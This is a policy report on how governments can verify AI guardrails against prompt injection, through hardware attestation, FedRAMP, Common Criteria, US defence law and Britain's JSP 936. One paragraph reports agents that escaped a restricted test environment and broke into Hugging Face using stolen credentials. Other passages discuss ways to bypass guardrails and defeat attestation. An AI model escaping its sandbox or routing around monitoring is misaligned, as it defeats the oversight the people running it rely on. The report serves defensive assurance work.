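The developer encrypts the model, the auditor encrypts the test, and both send them to a protected environment, which is the only place they can be decrypted. The environment runs the test and signs a record that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The record goes into a public log. When somebody later uses the model, another protected environment hashes the weights and stops if they don't match the record. This check also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

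The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer can't train on the test prompts because it never sees them. This would help with the problem of familiar test data that Young and Fomin found, though signing the score from an easy test doesn't make it more informative. A ministry could even test a vendor's filter on prompts from its own classified work, if its security officers accepted the protected environment as safe for that material.

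The prototype runs at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues put its cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but their price table implies about 48 times ($5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12). The 21.7 figure matches a central processor without protection. Even so, a test with as many inputs as SecureIQLab's, at an assumed 100 tokens each, would cost about $115, though it would take one machine 12 days. Protected graphics processors should be much faster.

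### What the verifier still has to trust

The verifier has to trust the company that made the hardware, because the signature only shows that this company's equipment produced the report. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Amazon are all American, which may concern a defence ministry outside the US. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same steps on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the test.

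The signing keys also have to stay secret. An attacker who extracts a key from the hardware can sign a false measurement for any software, and one who steals the developer's key can sign a malicious update that a ministry might approve as genuine.

The approved value is only as trustworthy as the process that produced it. A ministry that copies the value from the vendor's website can confirm only that it is running the vendor's version, which may contain a backdoor the vendor missed. If the software is open source and its build is reproducible, independent reviewers can compute the value themselves. For a closed product, a laboratory with access to the code could do the same, or at least publish the hash of the version it tested.

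Finally, all traffic has to go through the guardrail, because an attestation covers only the requests that reach it. If an agency's software has a second connection to the model, perhaps left over from a trial, requests can bypass a guardrail that passes every check. In the system built by Jin and colleagues, the wrapper is the agent's only route to a language model, but the developer could still run a second, unguarded copy for users who don't ask for proof. An agency can prevent this on its own network by giving the model's access credentials only to the guardrail.

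### Physical access and machines a government owns

In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines broke protections of this kind. Intel and AMD responded that these features are not designed to stop such attacks. Duddu and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, and say that KNOX's security properties would apply once manufacturers add defences. The earlier claim by Schnabl and colleagues that encrypted memory keeps out physical attackers now looks too optimistic.

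How much this matters to a government depends on who holds the machine and who wants the proof. If a ministry rents servers, the people who could tamper with them work for the cloud company, so the ministry must rely on that company's locks and staff checks. If the ministry owns the machine and only wants to know that nobody has changed the guardrail, its own guards and locked rooms cover most of the risk. Attestation then mainly protects it against remote intruders and administrators who never enter the server room.

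Attestation is weakest when a government has to prove something to an outsider. A defence ministry that sends a signed report to an ally or a parliamentary auditor has had the hardware in its own building, with as much time and expertise as it wanted to tamper with it. The outsider would need to inspect or seal the machine. Equipment that an enemy might capture, such as a computer in a vehicle, has the same weakness. A verifier can limit the damage from a stolen key by accepting reports only from a list of known machines and removing any that go missing.

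### Attestation on an isolated network

Attestation doesn't require an internet connection. Jin et al. and Duddu et al. both describe checks that a verifier can run offline. A ministry would place its own verifier inside the isolated network and bring in the hardware maker's certificates and the list of approved values. The verifier would generate its own freshness values, and the whole exchange would stay inside the network.

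AWS's protected environment is a feature of its cloud, so a ministry with its own servers would need something like Intel's version. The ministry would also have to run every model locally, because it could not reach the outside services used in the proof-of-guardrail experiments.

The main difficulty is keeping the verifier up to date. Staff who carry in a new version of the guardrail also have to bring its approved value, or the verifier will reject a legitimate update. They also need the hardware maker's latest list of withdrawn certificates and insecure firmware. Without that list, the verifier will keep accepting processors already known to be compromised.

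F5 adds thousands of attack patterns a month, and approving a new measurement for each batch would be a lot of work. An agency could measure the program and the pattern library separately and accept any library the vendor has signed. The library would stay current, but the agency would be trusting the vendor's signing key instead of checking each version.

### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

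On 28 September 2026 NVIDIA announced a platform that applies some of these ideas to agents. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes its two main parts. OpenShell is open-source software that runs an agent in an isolated workspace and controls its access to files, networks and other programs. Sentry is a watchdog that runs on a separate NVIDIA chip and can stop an agent that tries to leave the workspace.

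In one of NVIDIA's system designs, Sentry's chip sits between the agent and its model. This is a sensible answer to the routing problem, since the agent can't easily reach its model without going through the chip. But the platform enforces whatever rules the buyer writes, and Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* notes that it doesn't stop a model from making mistakes or being deceitful. An agent with permission to send email could still send the wrong thing.

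The platform may also produce evidence that outsiders can check. *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (Gibson, 2026) lists "attested telemetry" among Sentry's functions, which suggests signed records of what agents do. The article doesn't explain what the signature covers or who can verify it. Red Hat is working to integrate OpenShell with its AI platform and offers a technology preview of software containers that run in NVIDIA's protected hardware. Together, the integration and the containers could let an outsider confirm that OpenShell itself is unaltered.

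In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to Mint's *Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform could stop Hugging Face-style AI hacks*, NVIDIA vice president Justin Boitano said that the company's platform could have prevented the attack if OpenAI had used it in its early evaluations. This is partly plausible, because Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* reports that the agents combined software vulnerabilities with stolen credentials, and that OpenShell can keep real credentials out of the agent's workspace. However, the agents had already escaped a restricted environment, and only a test could show whether they could also have escaped OpenShell.

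No outsider seems to have published such a test. NVIDIA says that more than 100 organisations are working with the technology, according to The Indian Express' *Amid calls for ‘pacing,’ a new Nvidia safety tool* (2026). They include Palantir and Scale AI, which says it is using the design for government customers. The support of these partners and users is not a test result. A laboratory could recreate the conditions of the July incident on a closed network and run capable agents with and without OpenShell. The code is open, so the laboratory would not need NVIDIA's permission to start, although testing Sentry requires NVIDIA's hardware.

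OpenShell is also changing quickly. NVIDIA's documentation gave the version as 0.1.2 the day after the launch. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* lists version 0.1.6 on 27 October, which stopped gateways from starting without authentication, and version 0.1.7 on 3 November, which updated components with known vulnerabilities. A ministry that had approved the October version would have had a week before it had to choose between approving a new measurement and running vulnerable software that still matched the old one.

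## What FedRAMP and Common Criteria approval covers

Few agencies have the staff to re-examine a guardrail every time its maker changes it, so most rely partly on approvals from others. The two most important schemes in the US are FedRAMP, for cloud services, and Common Criteria, an international scheme in which licensed laboratories evaluate security products. Both involve serious outside scrutiny, but neither appears to have produced a public miss rate for any guardrail.

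### Amazon Bedrock Guardrails in GovCloud

Bedrock is an AWS service that gives customers access to language models from several developers, and GovCloud is a separate part of AWS's cloud for US government work. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) lists Guardrails among the Bedrock features "now approved" in GovCloud. FedRAMP High, since renamed Class D, is the programme's most demanding level.

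Guardrails does not appear in the official lists because agencies authorise whole cloud environments. FedRAMP's *United States Coast Guard* lists AWS GovCloud as a single item among the Coast Guard's authorisations. AWS's more detailed list of covered services, last updated on 11 November 2026, has an entry for Bedrock but none for Guardrails.

Guardrails is covered because AWS counts every generally available feature of a listed service as in scope unless AWS specifically excludes it. Assessors review and test new features "at the next opportunity for assessment", so a feature can be in scope before any assessor has looked at it.

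In June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced an interface that lets developers run single checks, such as one for prompt injection. The interface launched in seven regions, including three in the US but not GovCloud. Under AWS's rule, an agency in the Virginia region could treat the interface as covered once it was generally available, even though the interface's first assessment might be months away. The version of Guardrails in GovCloud had the same name but lacked this interface.

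AWS also lists what the certification covers for the models that Bedrock runs: secure transmission, the execution environment, access controls, encryption and monitoring. All of these protect the customer's data and the service. The list does not include how often a filter is right.

### From assessment to agency use

The FedRAMP assessment uses NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53 Revision 5. AWS's *Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* explains that an independent assessor recognised by FedRAMP checks the provider against these controls every year. The provider also publishes a report each quarter. Although the provider hires the assessor, the assessor is a third party as standards define the term. FedRAMP issues the certification.

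The controls cover matters such as who can log in, what the system records and how staff respond to incidents. The control on malicious code is perhaps the closest to a guardrail. It requires an organisation to install detection software, keep it up to date and deal with false positives, but it sets no limit on misses or false positives. An assessor can therefore pass an antivirus program without measuring how many viruses it finds, and could pass a prompt filter in the same way.

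FedRAMP assessments also include penetration testing, and a tester might well try some prompt injections. This would reveal specific weaknesses, but not how often the filter misses attacks. The control catalogue doesn't require assessors to measure that rate, but outsiders cannot rule out that one has, because only government staff and contractors can request AWS's full certification package.

FedRAMP describes its older type of certification, Rev5, as a "point-in-time assessment based primarily on a review of filed paperwork". It says the classes, from A to D, reflect how much information a provider has supplied and not the "security level" of its product, so a guardrail in a Class D service is not necessarily better at catching attacks than one in a Class B service.

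AWS's main US regions have a Rev5 FedRAMP certification that dates from May 2013, a decade before Bedrock launched. FedRAMP counts 107 authorisations for it, each of which is an agency's decision about AWS's cloud. The total doesn't show how many of those agencies use Bedrock or Guardrails.

Each agency must issue its own authority to operate for the system it builds on a cloud service, even if FedRAMP has approved the service. FedRAMP changed the name of its approval from "authorisation" to "certification" this year because, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*, "far too many people" took the old term to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk.

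For example, in its *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (2026), the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tells providers at that stage to prepare an assessment report, diagrams of the system and its data flows, an inventory of assets, and vulnerability scans. These would help VA establish where a veteran's question travels and whether the servers have known flaws. VA may ask for more documents, but its minimum requirements do not include a guardrail's error rates.

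AWS says agencies must not impose extra security requirements on a certified provider unless they have a demonstrable need and notify FedRAMP. However, an agency can test its own set-up without imposing anything on AWS, and it should, because the customer chooses the filter strength and writes the list of forbidden topics.

AWS claims in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that its content filters help customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. This is the only figure AWS advertises for the filters, and it is AWS's own. Even at face value, it means the filters miss at least 12% of harmful content, and "up to" allows for a much higher rate. AWS doesn't give the test set, the settings or a false-positive rate alongside the claim.

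### When the provider changes the filter

A certified service can change a great deal between annual assessments. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the notice that agencies receive depends on the type of change:

| Type of change | Examples from FedRAMP | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Updating security signatures, regular patching | None |
| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service | Within 10 business days after the change |
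| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way | 30 and 10 business days before the change, and again afterwards |

New attack patterns, like those F5 adds each month, resemble security signatures and would presumably count as routine. A retrained classifier is harder to categorize, because normal improvements in a regular development cycle are routine, but replacing one component with a similar one can be adaptive. The provider decides which category applies and keeps a record that FedRAMP can inspect. An agency might therefore learn about a new filter two weeks after it goes live, or not at all.

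If the automatic updates that AWS describes in its general documentation also apply in GovCloud, an agency that measured its filter's miss rate in March may have had a different filter by April. If AWS notified the agency after each model update, the agency would at least know when to repeat its test. Requiring AWS to get approval before blocking a new kind of attack would be unwise, since attackers could use the delay.

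The model whose outputs the guardrail checks can also change. In June, AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced approval for three more families of models in GovCloud. If an agency switches to one of them, the guardrail will receive outputs in a style that the agency's own tests may not have covered.

FedRAMP's new 20x certification could suit a product that changes every week, because providers must show continuously that their evidence matches the current state of the service. Someone would still have to add detection rates to that evidence. FedRAMP announced the first full 20x certification at Class C in November, and it will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications in June 2027.

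### Impact levels and the wording of approvals

The Defense Department grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), from the Defense Information Systems Agency, defines four impact levels. There is no level 1 or 3. AWS has approval at all four:

| Impact level | Data | AWS environment |
|---|---|---|
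| IL2 | Unclassified information without special controls | US East/West, GovCloud |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | GovCloud |
| IL5 | Controlled information and unclassified national security systems | GovCloud |
| IL6 | Classified information up to SECRET | Secret Region |

DISA builds on FedRAMP's assessment and adds its own requirements, such as limits on where data may be stored and who may administer the system. A service that passes receives a provisional authorisation to host defence work. The official responsible for a particular military system then decides whether to run that system on the service. Moving a filter from an IL2 environment to an IL6 one does not make it catch more attacks.

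An impact level alone doesn't show that the armed forces may use a service, so a brochure that offers "IL5" without naming the kind of permission is missing important information. In one edition of its catalogue, DoD Cyber Exchange listed the AI platform Ask Sage at IL5 but marked it "Not Authorized for Operational Use" because it had only interim permission for testing. About 20 other entries, some at IL6, carried similar marks, and one service was suspended. The date beside Ask Sage's entry is in January 2025, so its status may have changed.

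A buyer should always ask which class of FedRAMP certification a product holds. In August 2026, Class A replaced "FedRAMP Ready", which had meant that an assessor considered a service prepared for the full process. FedRAMP (2026) lets a company apply for Class A with a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines how the company's own controls worked over a period of months. A company certified this way can truthfully call its product FedRAMP Certified, even though the evidence may have been a report for commercial customers.

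"In process" is a label on FedRAMP's marketplace for a service that is working towards certification. "Aligned with FedRAMP" and "on a pathway to FedRAMP" are the vendor's own descriptions. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, warns that the programme doesn't recognise "FedRAMP Compliant" or "FedRAMP Equivalent" either. These four phrases may honestly describe a company's plans, but no outside body endorses them.

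Even a real certification may not cover everything a guardrail depends on. In November FedRAMP began listing the third-party resources within each service's assessed scope and showing which are certified. A buyer may now be able to find out before signing whether a guardrail sends prompts to another company's judge model.

### Validated cryptography

Many vendors also advertise FIPS 140-3 validation for their security products. FIPS 140-3 is a US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data, create signatures and protect keys. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and the two governments issue a certificate for particular versions of it.

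A guardrail needs good cryptography to protect its logs and to check that updates come from the vendor, both of which support artefact integrity. But the cryptographic module would encrypt the logs equally well if the filter missed every attack. "FIPS validated" on a guardrail's data sheet therefore describes one component, and a buyer should look up the certificate to see which one.

FedRAMP now expects this kind of encryption only for sensitive data, and no longer assumes that all federal customer data is sensitive. Providers must document where they use it so that each agency can decide whether that is enough. For a guardrail, the agency should check the stored prompts and logs in particular, because they may contain the secrets that the filter caught.

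### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

Common Criteria looks at products instead of cloud services. It has been an international standard since 1999, and more than 30 countries recognise one another's certificates within agreed limits. In the US, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency runs, oversees the scheme. An evaluation goes as follows:

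1. Government experts, vendors and laboratories write a protection profile for a class of products, such as firewalls. It describes the threats, the functions a product must have and the tests a laboratory must run.
2. The vendor writes a security target. This document names the product, its version and its settings, and states which requirements it claims to meet.
3. A licensed laboratory, which the vendor pays, examines and tests the product.
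4. NIAP reviews the laboratory's work, issues a certificate and adds the product to a public list.
5. After a minor change, the vendor can keep the certificate by showing that the change doesn't affect security. A major change requires a new evaluation.

A Common Criteria evaluation provides much better evidence than most of what guardrail vendors offer. The security target is public, so a buyer can see the exact version and settings tested. F5's public pages don't give these details for the product that scored 98.36%. The tests come from the protection profile, so the vendor can't pick easy ones.

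The result still depends on the profile. In 2002 Microsoft obtained a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000 under a profile that assumed non-hostile users and only casual attempts by attackers. The certificate was genuine, but it was little evidence that the system could withstand determined attack from the internet. A guardrail profile that assumed well-meaning staff would have the same defect.

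Most tests of network products have definite answers. A laboratory sets a firewall to block traffic from one address, sends a packet from that address and checks that it doesn't arrive. Intrusion-prevention systems, which search traffic for known attacks, are more like guardrails. To test one, the laboratory loads an attack signature and sends traffic that matches it. This confirms that the matching works, but doesn't measure what share of real attacks the vendor's signatures would catch.

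### The rule for national security systems

US policy gives these certificates unusual weight. A policy called CNSSP 11 requires agencies that buy commercial security products for national security systems to choose ones that meet NIAP's requirements. These systems include those that handle classified information or are used to command military forces. The policy also requires validated cryptography where it applies.

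NIAP evaluates products only against protection profiles it has approved, and no profile for AI guardrails appears to exist, either at NIAP or in the EU's newer scheme based on Common Criteria. Vendors therefore have no recognised way to get a guardrail's filtering certified. The official who authorises the system decides whether to put a guardrail on a classified network, and has to rely on other evidence.

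A vendor could still get a guardrail certified under NIAP's general profile for application software, which covers things like stored passwords, permissions and signed updates. The guardrail could then appear on the list of evaluated products, and the vendor could truthfully advertise this. A buyer would have to read the security target to learn that the evaluation did not include any prompt injection tests.

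### NIST's overlays and the European standard

Two newer efforts deal with AI directly. In one, NIST is writing overlays for its control catalogue, which are sets of controls selected and adapted for a particular use. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced the project, which covers five uses: assistants built on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

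Progress has been slow. NIST hoped to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it instead published *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline for predictive AI that comes before the first draft. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order that tells agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The January outline is still the latest document on NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

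The overlays for assistants and agents would be the most relevant to guardrails. The one for predictive AI may also matter, since a guardrail's classifier is a predictive model. None of them currently sets a test that a guardrail could pass or fail. The finished overlays may not either, because they will adapt a catalogue that mostly describes what an organisation should have in place, and organisations will be free to choose how much of them to use.

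The European standards body ETSI has got further, publishing EN 304 223, a security standard for AI models and systems, in January 2026. The standard is based on a British government code of practice and has 13 principles covering a system from design to disposal. Developers have to test a system before release, and operators have to test it before deployment and log what it does. The British code also recommends independent testers and treats a major update as a new version that needs fresh testing.

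These duties are sensible, and a ministry could put them into a contract. But EN 304 223 doesn't prescribe a set of attacks or a maximum miss rate, so a maker could carry out the required tests, document the results and conform whether its guardrail misses 1% of attacks or 40%.

### What a guardrail profile would have to specify

A Common Criteria profile could set such a limit. The table sketches what one might contain:

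| Element | Possible requirement | Fit with the present method |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | State who attacks, in which languages, through which inputs and how often | Good |
| Error rates | Limit both misses and false positives, at the same settings | Possible, but unusual |
| Test set | Keep the attacks secret and replace them regularly | Poor, since profiles usually publish their tests |
| Logging | Record every block, every error and every change of settings | Good |
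| Failure behaviour | Block the request if the classifier crashes or runs out of time | Good |
| Updates | Repeat the tests after changes to the model or the rules | Poor |

The elements marked "good" resemble what laboratories already do. To check failure behaviour, for example, a tester can switch off the classifier, send a request and see whether it reaches the model. Long inputs need the same check, because a product that examines only the first part of a document might let the rest through. A profile could also treat audit mode as a failure, which would prevent a vendor from certifying a product that only monitors requests.

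The threat model would need several versions, because an assistant that answers questions about travel rules faces careless users and perhaps an employee who misuses it out of boredom, while one that reads foreign documents faces hidden instructions written by an intelligence service. Common Criteria already allows a basic profile with add-on modules, so agents and retrieved documents could each have their own module. Agreeing on what belongs in the basic profile would be difficult, since vendors will prefer threats their products handle well.

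Error rates are harder to assess, because a laboratory normally decides whether a product meets each requirement. One precedent is a Common Criteria module for unlocking devices with a face or fingerprint, which limits how often the device may accept the wrong person or reject the right one. However, it relies largely on the developer's own trials, which the laboratory reviews. Guardrails also have to handle new prompts that attackers keep inventing, whereas the range of fingerprints a reader encounters is fairly stable.

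Suppose a guardrail profile allowed a miss rate of at most 1% in each category of attack, with 95% confidence. If the laboratory allowed up to three misses, it would need about 775 independent attacks per category. A guardrail with a true miss rate of 0.5% would still fail more than half the time, because it would miss about four attacks on average. The laboratory would need a much larger test to avoid failing good products.

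Repeated attempts cause the opposite problem. A product exactly at the 1% limit would pass about one test in 20. If its maker could retry every month with new attacks and keep the first success, the product would have an almost even chance of being certified within a year. The profile would have to limit attempts or require failures to be published. If the product uses a language model as judge, the laboratory should also send each attack several times, because a single block may have been luck.

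Publishing a firewall's tests does no harm, because a vendor that adjusts the firewall to pass them has made it obey its rules. Publishing a guardrail's tests would bring back the problem of familiar test data that Young and Fomin studied, so some of the tests would have to stay secret. Every laboratory would need access to the secret tests, which could leak. A vendor whose guardrail failed would also want to know why, and a full answer would reveal the attacks.

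Smart card evaluation offers a partial solution. The European laboratories that do this work share a catalogue of attack methods, keep some of it confidential and revise it as new methods appear. They also test adaptively, attacking each card in whatever way seems most promising. Common Criteria rates such an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it took. The UK AI Security Institute recorded that jailbreaking GPT-5.5 took six hours of expert work, a measure that would fit into this system quite easily. A guardrail profile could require that a skilled team with a copy of the product fail to find a reusable bypass within, say, ten working days.

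Updates would be the hardest thing for the scheme to handle. F5 would add about 60,000 attack patterns during a six-month evaluation. If each batch counted as a minor change, the certificate would eventually become almost meaningless, but vendors couldn't respond to new attacks if every batch were a major one. A profile could treat the pattern library separately, as an agency could for attestation. Vendors could then release new patterns as soon as they had tested them for false positives, but would have to send a new classifier or judge model back to the laboratory.

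That second test could be largely automatic if the laboratory ran it in protected hardware, using a method like that of Schnabl and colleagues. Each result would still give the vendor a hint about the secret set. Even if the vendor learned only whether the model had passed, these small hints would add up over dozens of updates. The laboratory would therefore have to keep writing new attacks, and somebody would have to pay for this as long as the product was on sale.

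## Testing and assurance inside defence ministries

No recognised scheme certifies how well a guardrail filters, so a defence ministry that wants to use one on a classified network has to do its own assessment. The US Congress has required AI testing by law and set a series of deadlines, while the British Ministry of Defence has issued a directive that makes senior officials answerable for AI in their parts of the organisation. In each country, the ministry is normally both buyer and assessor, which makes this second-party assessment.

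### Sections 1512, 1513 and 1533

The National Defense Authorization Act sets US defence policy each year. The version for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, and three of its sections are relevant to guardrails.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for all its AI. The policy must address prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks and tampering with models, and set standards for testing and auditing. The Pentagon must also review its own AI security and report to Congress. The report must analyse commercial "runtime capabilities" that could defend AI systems against threats, a description that fits guardrail products well.

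*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework that covers insider threats, poisoned data, tampering and theft, and then to change its contract rules to make companies follow it. The rules would apply to any contractor that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the Pentagon. The technology covered includes software for "evaluating the trustworthiness" of an AI system in use, so a guardrail vendor would probably fall under the rules even if its product contained no AI. Most of the listed risks concern artefact integrity and the vendor's own security practice.

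In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), Congress ordered a team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to develop a standard method for assessing AI models, including performance standards and test procedures. The Pentagon must then use this method to assess every "major" AI system.

| Deadline | What the Pentagon has to do | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the assessment team | 1533 |
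| 16 June 2026 | Adopt the AI security policy | 1512 |
| 16 June 2026 | Update Congress on the contractor framework | 1513 |
| 31 August 2026 | Report to Congress on its AI security | 1512 |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the organisations that lead on each type of AI use | 1533 |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment method | 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems | 1533 |

The contractor framework itself has no deadline. Congress asked only for a progress update.

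A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and a compromise would do serious harm. A staff assistant with a million users would qualify, but a tool that helps 60 specialists choose targets would not, no matter how dangerous its mistakes were. The Pentagon could still assess the smaller tool, but Section 1533 doesn't require it to.

The section also doesn't require an outside laboratory. It calls for procedures that let the Pentagon rely on assessments by other federal agencies, which could spare vendors from repeating the same test.

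### What the Pentagon had issued by late 2026

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the security policy or the contractor framework, or announced the assessment team. It may still have met the deadlines. The August report goes to two congressional committees, which may have received it without any public announcement.

A review of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which covers contractors' security, may also be delaying the contractor framework. Congress wanted the Pentagon to build the framework on existing schemes such as CMMC, and the law firm Crowell & Moring titled its note on Section 1513 *CMMC for AI?* (2026). According to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, the Pentagon suspended the next phase of CMMC on 13 July and began looking for ways to make it less burdensome.

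A Pentagon memo of 20 October gives its buyers contract templates for enforcing the Trump administration's rules against "woke" AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Under the White House policy behind the memo, a vendor that builds on someone else's model may have to disclose the classifiers and filters it has added. This could give a buyer useful information about a guardrail, but the policy exempts national security systems.

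The templates also include a complaints procedure. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a contractor has 15 business days to respond when the Pentagon gives written notice of an output that seems to break the rules. The Pentagon seems to have no published equivalent procedure for a guardrail that fails to stop a prompt injection.

For now, older law poses the greater risk to contractors. *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), in the National Law Review, warns that a company risks liability under the False Claims Act if it implies it has validated a model in conditions where it hasn't.

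### Cuts to the operational test office

While Congress was adding duties, the Pentagon cut the office that oversees testing of major weapons before the armed forces rely on them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46. The Washington Times (2025) gives the breakdown:

| Staff | Before | After |
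|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 82 | 30 |
| Military | 12 | 15 |
| Senior leader | not listed separately | 1 |
| Total | 94 | 46 |

Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected to save $300 million a year. Much of that presumably came from contractors, since 48 salaries cannot add up to that much. The Pentagon ended all the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre it funds, was doing for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

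Hegseth's complaint about speed has some merit for software, because a test report is of little use if the vendor has since replaced the classifier several times. But that is a reason to test faster, and it is hard to see how an office can do so with half the staff. Two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, called the cuts "dangerous" in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

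Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the results a year later. GAO reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the office had reduced the number of programmes it oversees, for several reasons. GAO also asked whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes and those on a faster purchasing route, and whether the office needs more secure workspace for classified work.

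GAO looked at weapons in general. The office's core duty is to oversee the largest programmes, and a guardrail that a command buys as a software subscription would rarely be among them. The cuts matter more when the guardrail is part of a larger system, such as a command system with a built-in assistant. New AI tools also seem likely to arrive by the faster route or inside classified programmes, where the office's duty to examine them is least clear.

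The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists Section 1507, which stops the Pentagon from eliminating certain "red teams" (staff who attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses) unless it first gives Congress a certification. Section 6603 calls for AI testing standards in the intelligence agencies. Apart from these provisions, there seems to be no public record of later changes to how the Pentagon tests AI before fielding it.

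### What JSP 936 asks of suppliers and officials

The British directive is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It applies to the ministry's own staff, who have to pass its requirements on to suppliers through contracts. Its cover note describes it as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools don't exist yet. The ministry does not appear to have published the second part, which contains the detailed guidance.

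AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standard of confidence as AI the ministry builds itself. A supplier has to demonstrate competence that matches the seriousness of the use and document where its training and test data came from. If it relies on third-party software, it must give "compelling arguments" that this doesn't undermine confidence in the result. A guardrail vendor that sends prompts to another company's judge model would have to explain why the ministry should trust that model too.

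Several other rules would suit a guardrail well:

- The project must set performance targets for the AI and demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the risk.
- Training data and verification data must be separate, and a separate team does the verifying.
- After an update, the project must test both the old behaviour and the new.
- If the ministry tested the AI in a different environment from the one where it will run, it must analyse the differences.

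JSP 936 goes further than FedRAMP because each project has to write down a target. But the project chooses its own target, and the public is unlikely to see it. The verification team has to be separate from the developers, but the directive does not require it to come from outside the ministry and the supplier.

Each major part of the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all of them have done so, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. This officer must ensure that every AI project in the organisation is properly assured. If the AI comes from abroad, as most commercial guardrails do, the officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. Each organisation's board sends the ministry's leadership an annual statement, which must be based on evidence that an auditor could check.

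Under the directive, each use of AI gets a risk rating, and riskier uses need approval from higher up. The rating reflects the risk that remains when the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". Suppose an assistant would be a major risk without a guardrail and a moderate one with it. The decision then moves down from a defence-wide committee to the organisation that wants the assistant, on the assumption that the guardrail works. A claim that understates the guardrail's miss rate could therefore reduce the scrutiny the project receives, including scrutiny of the claim itself. A careful officer would ask for the test results before accepting the lower rating.

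American officials have a deadline but may not yet have a method. British officials have an outline of a method and a person named on the form, but the ministry has no deadline for meeting the directive in full.

### An assurance case for a bought-in guardrail

An assurance case is the natural way to organise the evidence. It breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller, testable claims. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes this approach for the Pentagon, with a final phase for maintaining assurance once the system is in use.

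Take an invented example, in which a ministry wants an assistant that summarises intelligence reports for analysts with different clearances. The main claim is that analysts won't receive material they aren't cleared to see. The case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The search returns only documents the analyst may read | Tests of access permissions | Ministry |
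| The guardrail running is the approved version | Signed hardware report | Ministry, with the vendor's help |
| The guardrail stops most leaks and hidden instructions | Miss rate on the ministry's own documents | Ministry or cleared testers |
| Analysts can still do their work | False-positive rate at the same settings | Ministry or cleared testers |
| If the guardrail crashes, nothing gets through | Deliberate failure test | Ministry |
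| Updates don't undo any of this | Repeat tests after each change | Vendor and ministry |

F5's score of 98.36% would belong in the third row only with a further argument that the ministry uses the same version and settings as SecureIQLab did and faces similar attacks.

The first row matters more than the third, because a hidden instruction can't make the assistant reveal a forbidden document that the search never fetches, although it could still distort the summary. A good assurance case might therefore rely very little on the guardrail. This fits JSP 936, which allows a component to make some mistakes if the system as a whole stays safe.

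Vendors may not want to show the ministry how their products work internally. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) suggests dividing the assurance case into modules, so that a supplier can share its module's claims but hide the rest. This protects trade secrets, but the hidden part would contain what an assessor most needs, such as the training data and the failed tests. The paper acknowledges that this conflict between secrecy and assessment is fundamental. It also states that different auditors should reach the same verdict on the same case, but that objective criteria for this are difficult to write.

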